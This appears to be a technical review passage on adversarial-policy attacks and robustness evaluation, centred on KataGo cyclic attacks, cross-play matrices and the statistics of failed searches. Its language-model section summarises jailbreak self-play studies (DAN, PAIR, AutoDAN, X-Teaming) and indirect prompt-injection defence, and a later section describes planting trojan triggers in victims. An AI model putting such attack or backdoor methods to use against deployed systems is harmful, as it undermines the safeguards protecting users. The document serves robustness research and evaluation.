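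The researcher played policies from different training runs against each other. Adversaries from both variants with a normal blocker easily beat the runners from the five-adversary variant. The adversaries from the five-adversary variant did not beat the runners from the other variant. They had won in training because their victim was weak, which the researcher could not have learned from their rewards alone. Burst length did not correlate with robustness.

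The researcher then drew the one-adversary variant's results as a graph, with an arrow from each winner to each loser, and found loops. But the weakest win in a loop was only about 54%. That would be two and a half standard errors above an even score with 1,000 games per pairing, but less than one with 100. Searching many possible loops also makes it more likely that some arise by chance. The graph is therefore only modest evidence of cycling.

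### Reading a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix extends this kind of comparison to a whole training run. Researchers save a checkpoint of each side after every round, then play every adversary against every victim. Let $v_n$ be the victim after round $n$, and let $a_n$ be the adversary trained to beat it. The next victim, $v_{n+1}$, trains against $a_n$. For the rock-paper-scissors agents, the matrix of adversary returns is as follows:

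| | $a_0$ (paper) | $a_1$ (rock) | $a_2$ (scissors) | $a_3$ (paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ (rock) | **+1** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| $v_1$ (scissors) | −1 | **+1** | 0 | −1 |
| $v_2$ (paper) | 0 | −1 | **+1** | 0 |
| $v_3$ (rock) | +1 | 0 | −1 | **+1** |

The diagonal, in bold, pairs each adversary with the victim it trained against, so high values there mean the attacks worked. The cells just below the diagonal pair each victim with the adversary it has just trained to resist, so low values there mean the defences worked. In this example, every attack and every defence succeeded completely.

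The cells further below the diagonal pair victims with older adversaries. A victim that keeps what it has learned should have low values in every cell to the left in its row. Here $v_3$ loses every game to $a_0$, the first adversary, so it has forgotten that defence. The cells above the diagonal pair adversaries with older victims. There $a_2$ loses every game to $v_0$, which, together with $v_3$'s losses to $a_0$, shows the cycle.

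If both sides had made lasting progress, the adversary's scores would be high everywhere above the diagonal and low everywhere below it. If neither had learned anything, all rows and columns would look alike.

The training curves cover only a small part of the matrix. When $v_n$ finishes training, its opponent is $a_{n-1}$, which puts the pair just below the diagonal. The adversary then trains and becomes $a_n$, which puts the pair on the diagonal. With ten victims and ten adversaries, the curves include 19 of the 100 pairings at the end of a training phase, and measuring the other 81 requires separate games.

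### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Tseng and colleagues produced a matrix of this size for KataGo. Their first victim, $v_0$, was the network that the original cyclic-adversary had beaten, and that adversary was $a_0$. Each of nine rounds had two steps:

1. The previous victim continued to train, with 18% of its games against the frozen adversary $a_{n-1}$ and 82% in self-play, and became $v_n$.
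2. The previous adversary continued to train against the frozen $v_n$ and became $a_n$.

The self-play games were meant to preserve the victim's general skill. Each provided twice as much training data as a game against the adversary, because the victim learned from both players' moves instead of only its own. Self-play therefore supplied about 90% of the data. The victim's training stopped when its win rate levelled off, and the adversary's when it won most games at a chosen number of visits or reached a compute limit.

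The adversaries' nine training runs took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the victims. In one round, the victim trained for eight GPU-days and the adversary for 1,195. A chart that gives each round the same width would hide this difference in compute.

With at least 16 visits, the victims generally beat the adversary they had trained against and all earlier ones. At 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training with, though it rarely reached 100%. Newer adversaries did much better against older victims than older adversaries did against newer victims. The matrix therefore shows progress on both sides and no sign of the rock-paper-scissors pattern.

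The victims may have avoided forgetting because their training data still included games from every earlier round, which Tseng and colleagues had not planned. The adversaries' data from each round dropped out of their training set during the next round, so their success against older victims suggests that newer attacks also work on older networks. Results were less regular on the diagonal, where each adversary plays its own victim. The adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly there, probably because their training got stuck.

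At 300 visits, the win rate of the last victim, $v_9$, was too high to show all of its progress. It stayed at about 97% against $a_8$ throughout training, while at eight visits it rose from 49% to 74%.

The final victim, $v_9$, defended well against the nine earlier adversaries, $a_0$ to $a_8$, but the final adversary, $a_9$, still won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training $a_9$ took 26% as much compute as training $v_9$, counting all the earlier adversaries and victims that led to each. The defence did make the attack less effective, since the original adversary had won 97% of games against the original network at 4,096 visits.

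All the adversaries won by capturing a ring of stones, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to humans, and a person who can beat one version of the attack would almost certainly beat them all. The network seems to have learned defences against particular versions but not the general rule.

### Adversaries and opponents from outside the training loop

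The adversary $a_9$ descended from the adversaries that had trained the victim. It might have benefited from following the victim's development, or inherited those adversaries' narrow range of attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against $v_9$ without access to the victims from earlier rounds.

One of them, the atari-adversary, started from an early checkpoint of the original attack that did not yet use the ring. It often leaves stones in atari, meaning the opponent can capture them on the next move. After training with less than 5% of the victim's training compute, it won 81% of games when $v_9$ used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The other, the stall-adversary, started from the original cyclic-adversary and passes on its first few moves. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both had learned new versions of the cyclic attack.

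These adversaries show that $v_9$ is weak at 512 visits even against opponents that played no part in its development. If Tseng and colleagues had tested only these two adversaries at 4,096 visits, they would have seen almost no successful attacks, but the 59% for $a_9$ shows that $v_9$ has a weakness at 4,096 visits too. A single outside adversary can therefore overturn a good record from the training rounds if it succeeds, but its failure does not confirm that record.

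Testing the victim against an ordinary opponent from outside the loop shows whether its normal play has changed. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network beat $v_9$ in 66% of games, equivalent to a lead of about 115 Elo points. Training against adversaries had made the victim weaker at normal Go, even though most of its training games were still self-play. Its scores against those adversaries would not have shown this.

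Playing the same original network against every victim checkpoint would give the victim's curve a fixed opponent, just as a frozen victim does for an adversary's curve. But the score can't rise much once the victim wins nearly every game, and a victim that trains against this network may learn to beat it in particular.

Testing against a range of opponents makes it less likely that all the scores reach their limit at once. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) tests its language models against four opponents, including a random player and a tree search. The players swap roles so that neither benefits from always moving first.

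A reference opponent is most informative when it plays the agents both before and after self-play. *GameSmith* (2026) compares two ways of training language models to play games, one using automatically generated games and the other using three existing games. The table gives the percentage of match series that each model won against the same fixed language model.

| Training games | Before self-play | After self-play | Change |
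|---|---|---|---|
| Generated games | 39.7 | 42.5 | +2.8 |
| Three existing games | 26.7 | 33.5 | +6.8 |

After self-play, the model trained on generated games won 62.7% of series against the other model. But its lead over that model in scores against the fixed opponent fell from 13 points before self-play to nine afterwards, so it had not gained more from the training. *GameSmith* also attributes the ranking to the models' starting points. These scores measure how well the models play against one opponent, not how easily a trained adversary could exploit them.

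The reference can also be a fixed set of conditions. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot controller in turn with an adversary that disturbed it. They explain that each side has to adapt before the other has settled, which makes the updates erratic and can prevent convergence. Their curves show the controller's average return across a range of altered environments, measured at successive points in training over five random seeds. An upward slope therefore means that the controller copes better with those alterations, whatever the adversary is doing, but it does not show how the controller would fare against a new adversary that looks for other disturbances.

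### Language models that attack and defend

Since 2025, researchers have applied joint training to the safety of language models. The attacker writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer, and the defender tries to answer safely. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. A classifier then labels the request and the answer. The attacker also scores if the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

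The rewards for harm and refusal are exact opposites. The model also earns rewards for using the right format and, as attacker, for preserving the intent of the original request, so the attacker's and defender's total rewards need not be opposites. In training, the defender did badly at first, then improved steadily while the attacker's success declined.

A comparison model that trained only as a defender, on a fixed collection of attacks, had a better-looking training curve and soon gave almost no harmful answers. But on test sets of adversarial prompts, the 14-billion-parameter version did worse than the self-play model. Attacks from the WildJailbreak set succeeded 51% of the time against it and 27% against the self-play model. On the DAN ("Do Anything Now") set, the figures were 12% and 4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defender-only model had overfitted to its fixed attacks. The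 two training curves were not comparable, because only the self-play defender faced an attacker that was learning.

An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its prompts, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30% of its prompts. A defender can learn more from the wider range, but that range still includes only the tactics this attacker found.

Liu and colleagues also tested their models with three attack methods they had not used in training. X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation, PAIR repeatedly revises a single prompt, and AutoDAN searches for a prompt by optimisation. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after self-play training. These results come from a version that also trained on ordinary helpful answers.

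| Model (Qwen2.5) | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 88.0 to 62.0 | 29.7 to 14.8 | 51.8 to 45.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 88.0 to 80.0 | 30.5 to 18.5 | 55.5 to 33.6 |
| 14 billion parameters | 76.0 to 66.0 | 21.8 to 10.8 | 17.0 to 10.5 |

Every figure fell, so the training did more than teach the defender to resist its training partner, but most X-Teaming attacks still succeeded. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender in a Nash equilibrium would give a safe answer to any prompt, as judged by the reward model, though they acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. X-Teaming does not test the proof directly, because it attacks over several turns and the training game had only one. PAIR and AutoDAN use a single prompt and succeeded in 10% to 45% of cases, although other classifiers judged those answers.

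Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained separate attacker and defender models, switching between them every ten training steps. The attacker trained alone first, so it began joint training with high rewards. The defender then improved, and both rewards fluctuated before settling after about 500 steps. In the experiment with the larger attacker, the success rate of attacks on the HarmBench test set fell from 18.8% for the untrained defender to 4.7%, but on DAN it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%.

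Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference. Their attacker had converged on a few ways of framing its requests, so the defender may never have trained against prompts like those in DAN. The defender's curve would settle in the same way whether it had become safe in general or had only learned to handle those few framings.

A high defender curve can also result from a weak attacker. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started both models from scratch, the defender dominated because deflecting poor attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Attacks on DAN succeeded against the trained defender 29% of the time on average when the attacker had no head start, and 23% when it had one. The standard deviation across the three runs of each version was about six points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

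Even scores on a fixed test set are comparable only if the test conditions match. Liu and colleagues report that 22% of DAN attacks succeeded against their seven-billion-parameter defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues list 37% for the same training method, a figure they took from another paper. Both papers give about 39% for the untrained model, so self-play training either nearly halved the success rate or hardly changed it, depending on which figure is right.

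Attacks that adapt to the finished defender are closer to the outside adversaries in Go. *CoDeL* (2026) trained a defender together with its attacker to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. The finished defender was then tested, without further training, against two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence they face. The first set succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against the best competing defence, and the second succeeded 12.4% of the time. Both sets build on AgentDojo, the benchmark used to train the defender, so it faced new attacks on familiar kinds of task. Like an adversary's win rate in Go, these success rates are only lower bounds on how often an attack could succeed.

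## Why a failed attack does not show that the victim is robust

A victim can beat an adversary trained against it and still not be robust. Concluding that it is robust assumes that training would have found a winning adversary if one existed, but training is a search through possible policies and can end without reaching one that wins. A failed attack gives a lower bound of zero or less on the victim's exploitability, and every victim, however weak, meets that bound.

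The same problem arises when researchers measure robustness by the compute an attack needs, as Tseng and colleagues do. This measure depends on the least compute any training method would need, including methods nobody has tried. If an attack succeeds after 500 GPU-days, that minimum is at most 500, but a failure after 500 doesn't show that the minimum is higher, because a better method might succeed with 50.

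KataGo's history shows how long a weakness can go unnoticed. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against the program and used it for analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses their adversaries found. People who want to get better at Go have little reason to try strategies that lose to a beginner.

### How much a failed search should raise confidence

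Let $p$ be the probability, before the attack, that the victim is robust, meaning that no adversary can beat the baseline. Let $d$ be the search's detection rate, the probability that it finds an exploit if one exists. A robust victim always survives the search, and a vulnerable one survives with probability $1-d$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{search failed}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}.$$

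Suppose that 50 out of 100 victims are robust. A search with a detection rate of 80% beats 40 of the 50 vulnerable victims, so 60 victims survive, and 50 of those (83%) are robust. A search with a detection rate of 30% beats only 15, so 85 survive. Of those, 50 (59%) are robust, which is only slightly more than the original 50%.

| Probability of robustness before the attack | After a failed search with $d$ = 30% | After a failed search with $d$ = 80% |
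|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 56% |
| 50% | 59% | 83% |
| 80% | 85% | 95% |

Repeating the search helps if the runs fail independently. If each run has a 30% chance of finding an exploit in a vulnerable victim, five failures raise the probability that the victim is robust from 50% to 86%. But runs that share an algorithm and settings may also miss the same exploits. Suppose the method cannot reach the exploit in half of the vulnerable victims, whatever the random seed, and finds it in 60% of runs against the rest. The detection rate of a single run is still 30%, but five failures raise the probability of robustness only to 66%, and further failures cannot raise it above 67%.

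Researchers seldom know the detection rate, but the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go allow a rough estimate. The final adversary beat the victims from every round, so all nine had a weakness. Yet three of the nine adversaries did badly against their own victims once those victims used 16 or more visits. If the detection rate is six in nine, a failed attack would raise the probability that a victim is robust from 50% to 75%. Against the last victim at 4,096 visits, one adversary won 59% of its games and two others won 5% or less, which suggests a detection rate nearer one in three and would raise the probability only to 60%. These estimates are crude because the samples are tiny and the runs were related and differed in length, but they suggest that the detection rate depends on how much the victim searches.

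The formula also treats robustness as all or nothing, but victims differ in how often they lose and in how many resources an attacker needs to beat them. A failed attack can therefore be good evidence that a victim is hard to beat, even when it provides little evidence about whether any attacker could beat it.

### Sampling error and search error

An adversary that wins none of its test games may still have a win rate above zero. If its true win rate is $q$, it loses 50 independent games in a row with probability $(1-q)^{50}$. That probability is 2.5% when $q$ is about 7%, so about 7% is the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval after 50 straight losses. With no wins in 400 games, the upper limit is about 0.9%, and with none in 1,000 it is about 0.4%.

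These limits apply only to the adversary that played the games. They measure sampling error, which shrinks as the researcher plays more games. Extra games do not reduce search error, the gap between that adversary and the best one possible. For instance, the pass-adversary lost 1,000 straight games to the KataGo victim with restricted passing, but the cyclic-adversary later succeeded against the same victim.

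A narrow confidence interval near zero can give a false impression of certainty about the victim's robustness. A result of "0 of 1,000 games, upper limit 0.4%" is a precise measurement of only one adversary's win rate. If the victim had a 50% chance of being robust before the search, and the search had a 30% chance of finding a successful adversary if one existed, a failed search raises the probability that the victim is robust to only 59%.

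### How a search can miss an exploit

The Go researchers describe many of their own stalled runs, which show several ways an attack can fail against a vulnerable victim.

The simplest reason an attack can fail against a vulnerable victim is that its training stopped too early. Tseng and colleagues planned to train their seventh-round adversary for 200 million steps, but its win rate began to rise faster at 190 million, so they continued to 372 million. They also found progress hard to forecast. One of their later adversaries levelled off with almost no wins against a victim using 4,096 visits, and they say its curve could fit either a permanent plateau or a sudden late rise like that of the original cyclic-adversary.

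An adversary may also fail because it never wins often enough to learn. If it receives a reward only at the end and loses every game, no move looks better than any other. KataGo's training method reduces this problem by also training the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point on the board. Wang and colleagues note that their adversary could learn from these predictions even in games it lost, but they are not always enough. In the fourth round of the later study, the adversary trained against an intermediate version of the victim and then moved to the finished version at 64 visits. It won 3% of games and showed no sign of improving. More training against the intermediate version raised its win rate only to 5%. Training went better once the researchers started the finished victim at four visits and gradually increased its search. The victim was the same throughout,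 so its apparent resistance at 64 visits came largely from the order in which the adversary met its opponents.

A search can also get stuck in a local optimum. The three unsuccessful adversaries in the nine rounds may have failed this way, by refining the first attack that worked a little. In a separate test, an adversary started with the superhuman victim's own weights. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps, by which time adversaries in other runs had made clear progress. This was probably because strong ordinary play is too different from the strange play needed to set the trap.

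An adversary can lose an exploit it has already found if its training is unstable, as the falling scores in Laser Tag suggest. Tseng and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an adversary against a KataGo network from December 2023. When they raised the victim's search from 128 to 256 visits too soon, the adversary's win rate dropped sharply and it stopped learning well. It recovered after they returned the victim to 128 visits.

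Unsuitable settings had already held the same adversary back. It had learned to prolong games with ko fights, in which the players repeatedly capture and recapture, until the games reached the move limit. The program then scored the unfinished board, so the adversary could win from a position that it would have lost if play had continued. At one point 59% of its training games ended this way. Counting these games as losses reduced the share to 22%, and penalizing them more than ordinary losses reduced it to zero. The victims also chose their moves by slightly different rules in training than in evaluation, so some adversaries that did well in training did much worse when evaluated.

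Finally, the attacker's design may prevent it from using an exploit. The adversaries in Go normally predict the victim's replies from the victim's network alone, as if the victim did not search. With this shortcut, the pass-adversary won 15% of its games against KataGo with eight visits. With the same network, it won 88% when Wang and colleagues let it simulate the victim's search as well. A researcher who had tried only the shortcut would have greatly underestimated the victim's weakness. Simulating the search multiplies the attacker's compute by the victim's number of visits, which makes it impractical against a victim that searches thousands of positions.

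Human attackers can also fail against a vulnerable victim. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network uses an exploit in which the victim needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. A Go expert on the team studied this exploit and could reproduce it when the victim used a single visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits because they could not set up the board precisely enough. The trained adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

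### Victims that fell to a fresh attack

Several victims looked robust against an existing adversary but lost to one trained against them. The table's middle column gives the existing adversary's result, and the last column gives the result after new training.

| Victim | Older adversary's wins | New or retrained adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner fine-tuned in You Shall Not Pass | About 10% | At least as high as the original attack's 86% to 87% |
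| KataGo, May 2023 | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits; 0 of 400 at 1,600 | 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits; 17.5% of 40 at 100,000 |
| A later KataGo network | 0%, visits not stated | 92%, visits not stated |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 |
| Go agent with a vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

This pattern first appeared in robot victims. Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned one runner against the adversary alone and another against a mixture of the adversary and the normal blocker. The adversary's win rate against each runner fell from 87% to around 10%. The runner trained on the mixture kept most of its ordinary skill, although the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 48% to 57%. The researchers then trained new adversaries in the same way against the fine-tuned runners, and these won at least as often as the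 original adversary had before the fine-tuning.

The new adversaries won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original adversary never touched it. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have worked against the kind of confusion that the runners had trained on, but it left them open to physical interference. Gleave and colleagues say that the new adversaries also beat the original runner, which would mean that fine-tuning did not create this weakness. That claim conflicts with the internship project's account of the loop among these policies, in which the original runner beats the second new blocker.

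In Go, KataGo's lead developer began training against the cyclic attack in December 2022. He selected positions by hand, including near-identical pairs with different outcomes, and about 0.08% of self-play games started from them. By May 2023, the original cyclic-adversary could no longer beat the newer network when it used even modest search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, which raised its win rate against the newer network to 47% but lowered its win rate against the older one from 97% to 56%. The extra training adapted the attack to the newer network without making the adversary stronger in general.

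KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its judgement of the board from small neighbouring areas. Its developer had suggested that it might learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go agent with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The new agent reached about the level of top professionals when it used 32,768 visits per move. The old cyclic-adversary won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Even these few wins were a warning, because the adversary loses to amateurs and should hardly ever beat a player of this standard by ordinary means. After further training, the adversary could beat the new agent reliably.

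Differences in search do not explain the higher win rates for the May 2023 network and the vision transformer. In both cases the retrained adversary faced a victim that searched more, which usually makes a victim harder to beat. The figures for the later KataGo network are harder to interpret, because the rise from 0% to 92% is reported without a visit count. In more detailed tests against the December 2023 network, the best win rate at 4,096 visits was 65%. The May 2024 network gives the cleanest comparison, because both adversaries played at 4,096 visits. An adversary that had beaten the December network won 3% of its games, and another, trained against the May network, won 75%.

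In every row of the table, the older adversary had trained against a different victim. Its failure shows that the new victim had learned to resist that adversary, or that the exploit did not transfer, but it is almost no evidence of what a search aimed at the new victim would find. Such a test may almost never detect a vulnerable victim. Czempin and Gleave criticize Guo and colleagues for testing their hardened victims against existing adversaries without running new attacks on them.

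Two other Go results show that transfer tests can badly underestimate a weakness. Without training against Leela Zero, another strong program, the cyclic-adversary won only 6.1% of its games against it, but a Go expert who had learned the same exploit beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. The adversary that made the December 2023 network give up two stones did much worse against earlier KataGo networks. When KataGo's developer examined those networks, he found that they misevaluated the same kind of position, so they probably had the weakness even though this adversary rarely exploited it.

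The cases in the table show that resistance to an old adversary is poor evidence of robustness, but they don't show what proportion of untested victims are vulnerable. Four of the five victims play Go, and all four lost to versions of the same exploit. Researchers are also more likely to write up a successful attack than a failed one.

### What the defences achieved

The defences did make some attacks harder. Wang and colleagues found that adversaries needed more compute for each percentage point of win rate against the May 2023 network than against the undefended one. At 100,000 visits, the retrained adversary won seven of 40 games (confidence interval roughly 7% to 33%). The original adversary had won 72% of 50 games against the undefended network at 10 million visits. The researchers think it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could take too much compute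 to be practical.

Later attacks also weakened as the victim searched more. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape in every game, which led Tseng and colleagues to suspect that the defence had left fewer ways to attack. The attack that gives up two stones did worse, with a win rate that fell steeply beyond about 1,000 visits. In that attack, the victim's loss comes only a few moves after its mistake, so the victim can detect it in time by searching deeper. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come much earlier before the capture.

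The same researchers judged how much search helps by comparing each adversary with a copy of the victim whose search stayed fixed. Any player that searches more should start to beat such a copy. Extra search helped the defended victims about as much as expected against the weaker adversaries, but a victim needed more search to beat the strongest ones than to beat its own copy, so it did worse against them than its general strength would suggest.

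More defensive training did not always mean that an attack needed more compute. Starting from an earlier adversary, the attack that beat the December 2023 network took 1,098 GPU-days of additional training. The May 2024 network had trained for longer on adversarial positions, including some from that attack, but a new attack from the same starting point beat it after 293 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues doubt that the December network was harder to exploit. They suspect that the first attack was slow because its adversary trained against a long sequence of opponents and happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. If someone had stopped that training after 300 GPU-days, the slow progress might have looked like evidence that the December network was more robust.

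The attack on the vision transformer took a relatively large amount of compute. Retraining the cyclic-adversary took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the victim. Counting the adversary's original training, the attack used more than four times as much compute as the victim's training. The result shows that this agent has the weakness too, but not that an attacker starting from scratch could have found it with little compute.

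A defence that increases the compute needed for an attack is useful if few attackers have 1,000 GPU-days available, and a defence that fails only at low search is useful if the program always searches deeply. But this is a narrower claim than robustness, and it holds only against the attack methods that researchers have tried. Czempin and Gleave acknowledge that they tested their population-trained victims with a single attack method, and that another method might exploit these victims.

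### Cases that remain open

The attack on Simple Push without its communication channel failed, and no later attack on that version succeeded, so it remains unclear whether the victim was robust. The game has only a few broad strategies, so the self-play agents may have come close to an equilibrium. The attack succeeded once Czempin and Gleave added the 50-token channel, which shows that the algorithm can learn to exploit a victim in this game.

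That success is only limited evidence about the original victims. The victims in the second experiment had trained with the channel, and having to ignore 50 irrelevant signals may have given them a weakness that the original victims never had. But a defender can also mislead the aggressor through its movements, without tokens. If that is why the aggressor was easier to attack, the original aggressor may have had the same weakness, and the attack may have failed to find it. The published results are consistent with either explanation.

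When Bui and colleagues repeated the original attack in Sumo Ants, the adversary won far fewer games than an ordinary opponent, so the search had clearly missed better policies. The failure is mainly evidence about the attack and should barely change estimates of the victim's robustness.

The attack on the ants may have failed because Gleave and colleagues reused settings they had tuned on two humanoid games, without a separate search for the ants. Their explanation, that an ant controls less of its victim's input, may also be correct. Comparing a game used for tuning with one that was not cannot separate these explanations. The attacks by Guo and colleagues and by Bui and colleagues used different rewards and also failed to show a weakness when a draw counts as half a win. This is somewhat better evidence that the ants are robust, though the methods are similar enough that they could all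 miss the same weakness.

Failed attacks on small Go boards are also hard to interpret. Tseng and colleagues' adversaries succeeded with their characteristic attacks only on boards of at least 11×11, and some needed 15×15. Smaller boards may leave too little room for these attacks, and KataGo may play almost perfectly on them. But more than half of the adversaries' training games were on the full 19×19 board and only 2.9% were on 9×9, so Tseng and colleagues accept that more training on small boards might have uncovered an attack.

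The vision transformer shows that an agent can have a weakness even on a board size where the attack fails. Its adversary's cyclic attack succeeded only on boards larger than 11×11. The researchers then built an 11×11 position by hand in which Black was winning, and with 512 visits of search the agent gave White an 80% chance of winning. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced that estimate to 2%. With 2,048 visits, the agent evaluated the original position correctly. It therefore misevaluates rings on this board size when its search is limited, although nobody has shown that an opponent could steer a real game into such a position.

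## Checks that separate a robust victim from a failed search

A failed attack is better evidence of robustness if researchers can show that their search would probably have found a weakness. They can try the search on victims with known weaknesses, compare its results with exact answers in small games, and expand it to cover more settings and kinds of attack. They can also test the victim against adversaries trained elsewhere, since a single success proves that it is vulnerable. Only an exact calculation or a mathematical proof can establish a limit on what any adversary could achieve.

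### Running the same attack on a baseline victim

The simplest check is a positive control. The researcher attacks a baseline victim, trained by plain self-play, with the same attack algorithm, training budget and settings used against the hardened victim. If the attack fails against both, the experiment provides little evidence about the defence, because a software bug or a bad learning rate would produce the same result.

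Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) used this control to test PATROL, a defence that trains several policies for each side and improves each one against its strongest current opponent. They attacked PATROL victims and three kinds of self-play victims in six games, changing only the victim between attacks. In five games, adversaries won less often against PATROL victims than against self-play victims. In Sumo Ants there was no clear difference, with p-values above 0.5. Adversaries do badly against every kind of victim in that game, so the control failed and the result is not evidence for the defence.

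The baseline victim also has to play well. One of the three kinds of victim learned with an older algorithm, A3C. In simulated Pong, a publicly released opponent beat A3C victims playing the second side in 98% of games, compared with 54% for ordinary self-play victims and 48% for PATROL victims. An adversary could beat the A3C victims through competent play alone, so beating them would not show that the attack can find a hidden weakness.

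The hardened PATROL victims were generally better players, which would lower an adversary's win rate even if the defence had not removed any particular weakness. Comparing each adversary with the victim's own training partner corrects for much of this difference in skill. The average adversary won more often than the partner against ordinary self-play victims, but less often against PATROL victims.

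Guo and colleagues conclude that the attack could not find a stronger opponent for PATROL victims than the partner the victims trained with. But an adversary that scores below that partner is not a best response, because the partner is already a better policy. The researchers could have trained another adversary starting from the partner's weights. It would have begun at the partner's score, and any lasting improvement would have revealed a weakness in the victim.

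Even a successful control doesn't show that the attack suits the hardened victim. In Go, the method that beat the undefended KataGo network produced three adversaries against the hardened network $v_9$, and two of them won at most 5% of games at 4,096 visits.

A weakened copy of the hardened victim is a closer control. In Go, researchers can weaken a victim by reducing its search, and Tseng and colleagues found that the victims from their nine rounds were always vulnerable at one visit. An attack that fails even at one visit is probably faulty. If it succeeds at one visit but fails at 4,096, the software works and the extra search caused the failure, either by protecting the victim or by making the exploit harder to learn.

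Learning curves from two attacks are comparable only if the settings match. The atari-adversary learned to beat $v_9$ at low visits with less compute than the original adversary had needed against the undefended network. But Tseng and colleagues had also changed the attack. They played 54% of training games on the full-size board instead of 35%, and brought the victim's training settings closer to those used in evaluation. The lower compute therefore may not mean that the defence made KataGo easier to exploit. A proper control would have repeated the attack on the undefended network with the new settings.

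### Planting a weakness on purpose

The baseline victim's weakness may be unusually easy to find. For a stricter control, a researcher can plant a weakness in a copy of the hardened victim and ask a colleague to run the search without telling them what the weakness is.

Guo and colleagues describe trojan attacks on two-player games, which would be suitable for testing a search. The attacker tampers with the victim's training so that the victim plays normally until its opponent makes a particular series of moves, then plays badly. Guo and colleagues left these attacks out of their study because their attacker has no access to the victim's training. A researcher testing a search has that access and can plant many different triggers.

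If the search finds 12 of 20 planted weaknesses, its estimated detection rate for weaknesses of this kind is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. The interval is wide, but it is more informative than the result from a single baseline victim, which the attack either beats or doesn't.

The researcher can also control the difficulty by changing the length of the trigger. If the adversary has eight actions and begins by choosing among them at random, it plays a given series of three moves once in every $8^3 = 512$ attempts on average, and a given series of six moves once in every 262,144. In a million attempts it would set off the shorter trigger about 1,950 times and the longer one about four times. If a search always finds the short triggers and never the long ones, the researcher can report that limit.

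Planted triggers may be harder to find than natural weaknesses, because the adversary gains nothing until it completes the whole series of actions. A fair test would therefore include weaknesses that an adversary can exploit partially, such as a victim's learned habit of neglecting one part of the board.

### Comparing the search with exact answers

In a small game, a computer can calculate the exact best response, so researchers can measure how much of a victim's exploitability their search finds. Timbers and colleagues did this for an attacker that combines tree search with a neural network. The attacker can query the victim's policy, which it uses to estimate how likely each hidden card is. If the victim is equally likely to be dealt a king or a jack, and bets 80% of the time with a king and 20% with a jack, then after a bet, the victim holds a king in 80% of the attacker's simulations.

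The table shows the attacker's results as the total that an opponent can win from the victim over both player positions. A "table" attacker uses no network and instead stores a separate estimate for every situation, which is possible only in small games. A2C is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Game | Victim | Attacker | Exact value | Value found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
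| Liar's Dice | Random | Table | 1.56 | 1.52 | 97% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | Network | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained with A2C | Network | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random | Table | 4.74 | 4.72 | 99.6% |
| Leduc poker | Random | Network | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained with A2C | Network | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| No-limit poker | Always folds | Network | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
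| No-limit poker | Always calls | Network | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |
| No-limit poker | Random | Network | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |

The share of a victim's weakness that is found varies widely even within no-limit poker. The attacker found only 69% of the weakness in a victim that always calls, even though the opponent should obviously bet heavily with good hands. The hand-made poker heuristic showed the opposite pattern, finding 99% against this victim but only 65% against the random one. Using the better of the two results for each victim would give a share of about 99% or higher for all three.

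These victims were all very easy to exploit. The A2C agents were slightly more exploitable than players that moved at random. In Leduc poker, the attacker fell 0.32 short of the exact value against the A2C agent, which hardly matters when the total is 4.78. With the same shortfall against a hardened victim whose total exploitability is 0.3, it would find nothing. Calibration should therefore include victims close to equilibrium, such as checkpoints of an equilibrium-seeking program from different stages of training.

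Timbers and colleagues also tested ordinary opponents. A nearly unexploitable Leduc player won 0.72 per game from the A2C agent, about 30% of what they estimated was possible. A trained attacker can therefore find most of a weakness that a strong general player leaves largely unexploited.

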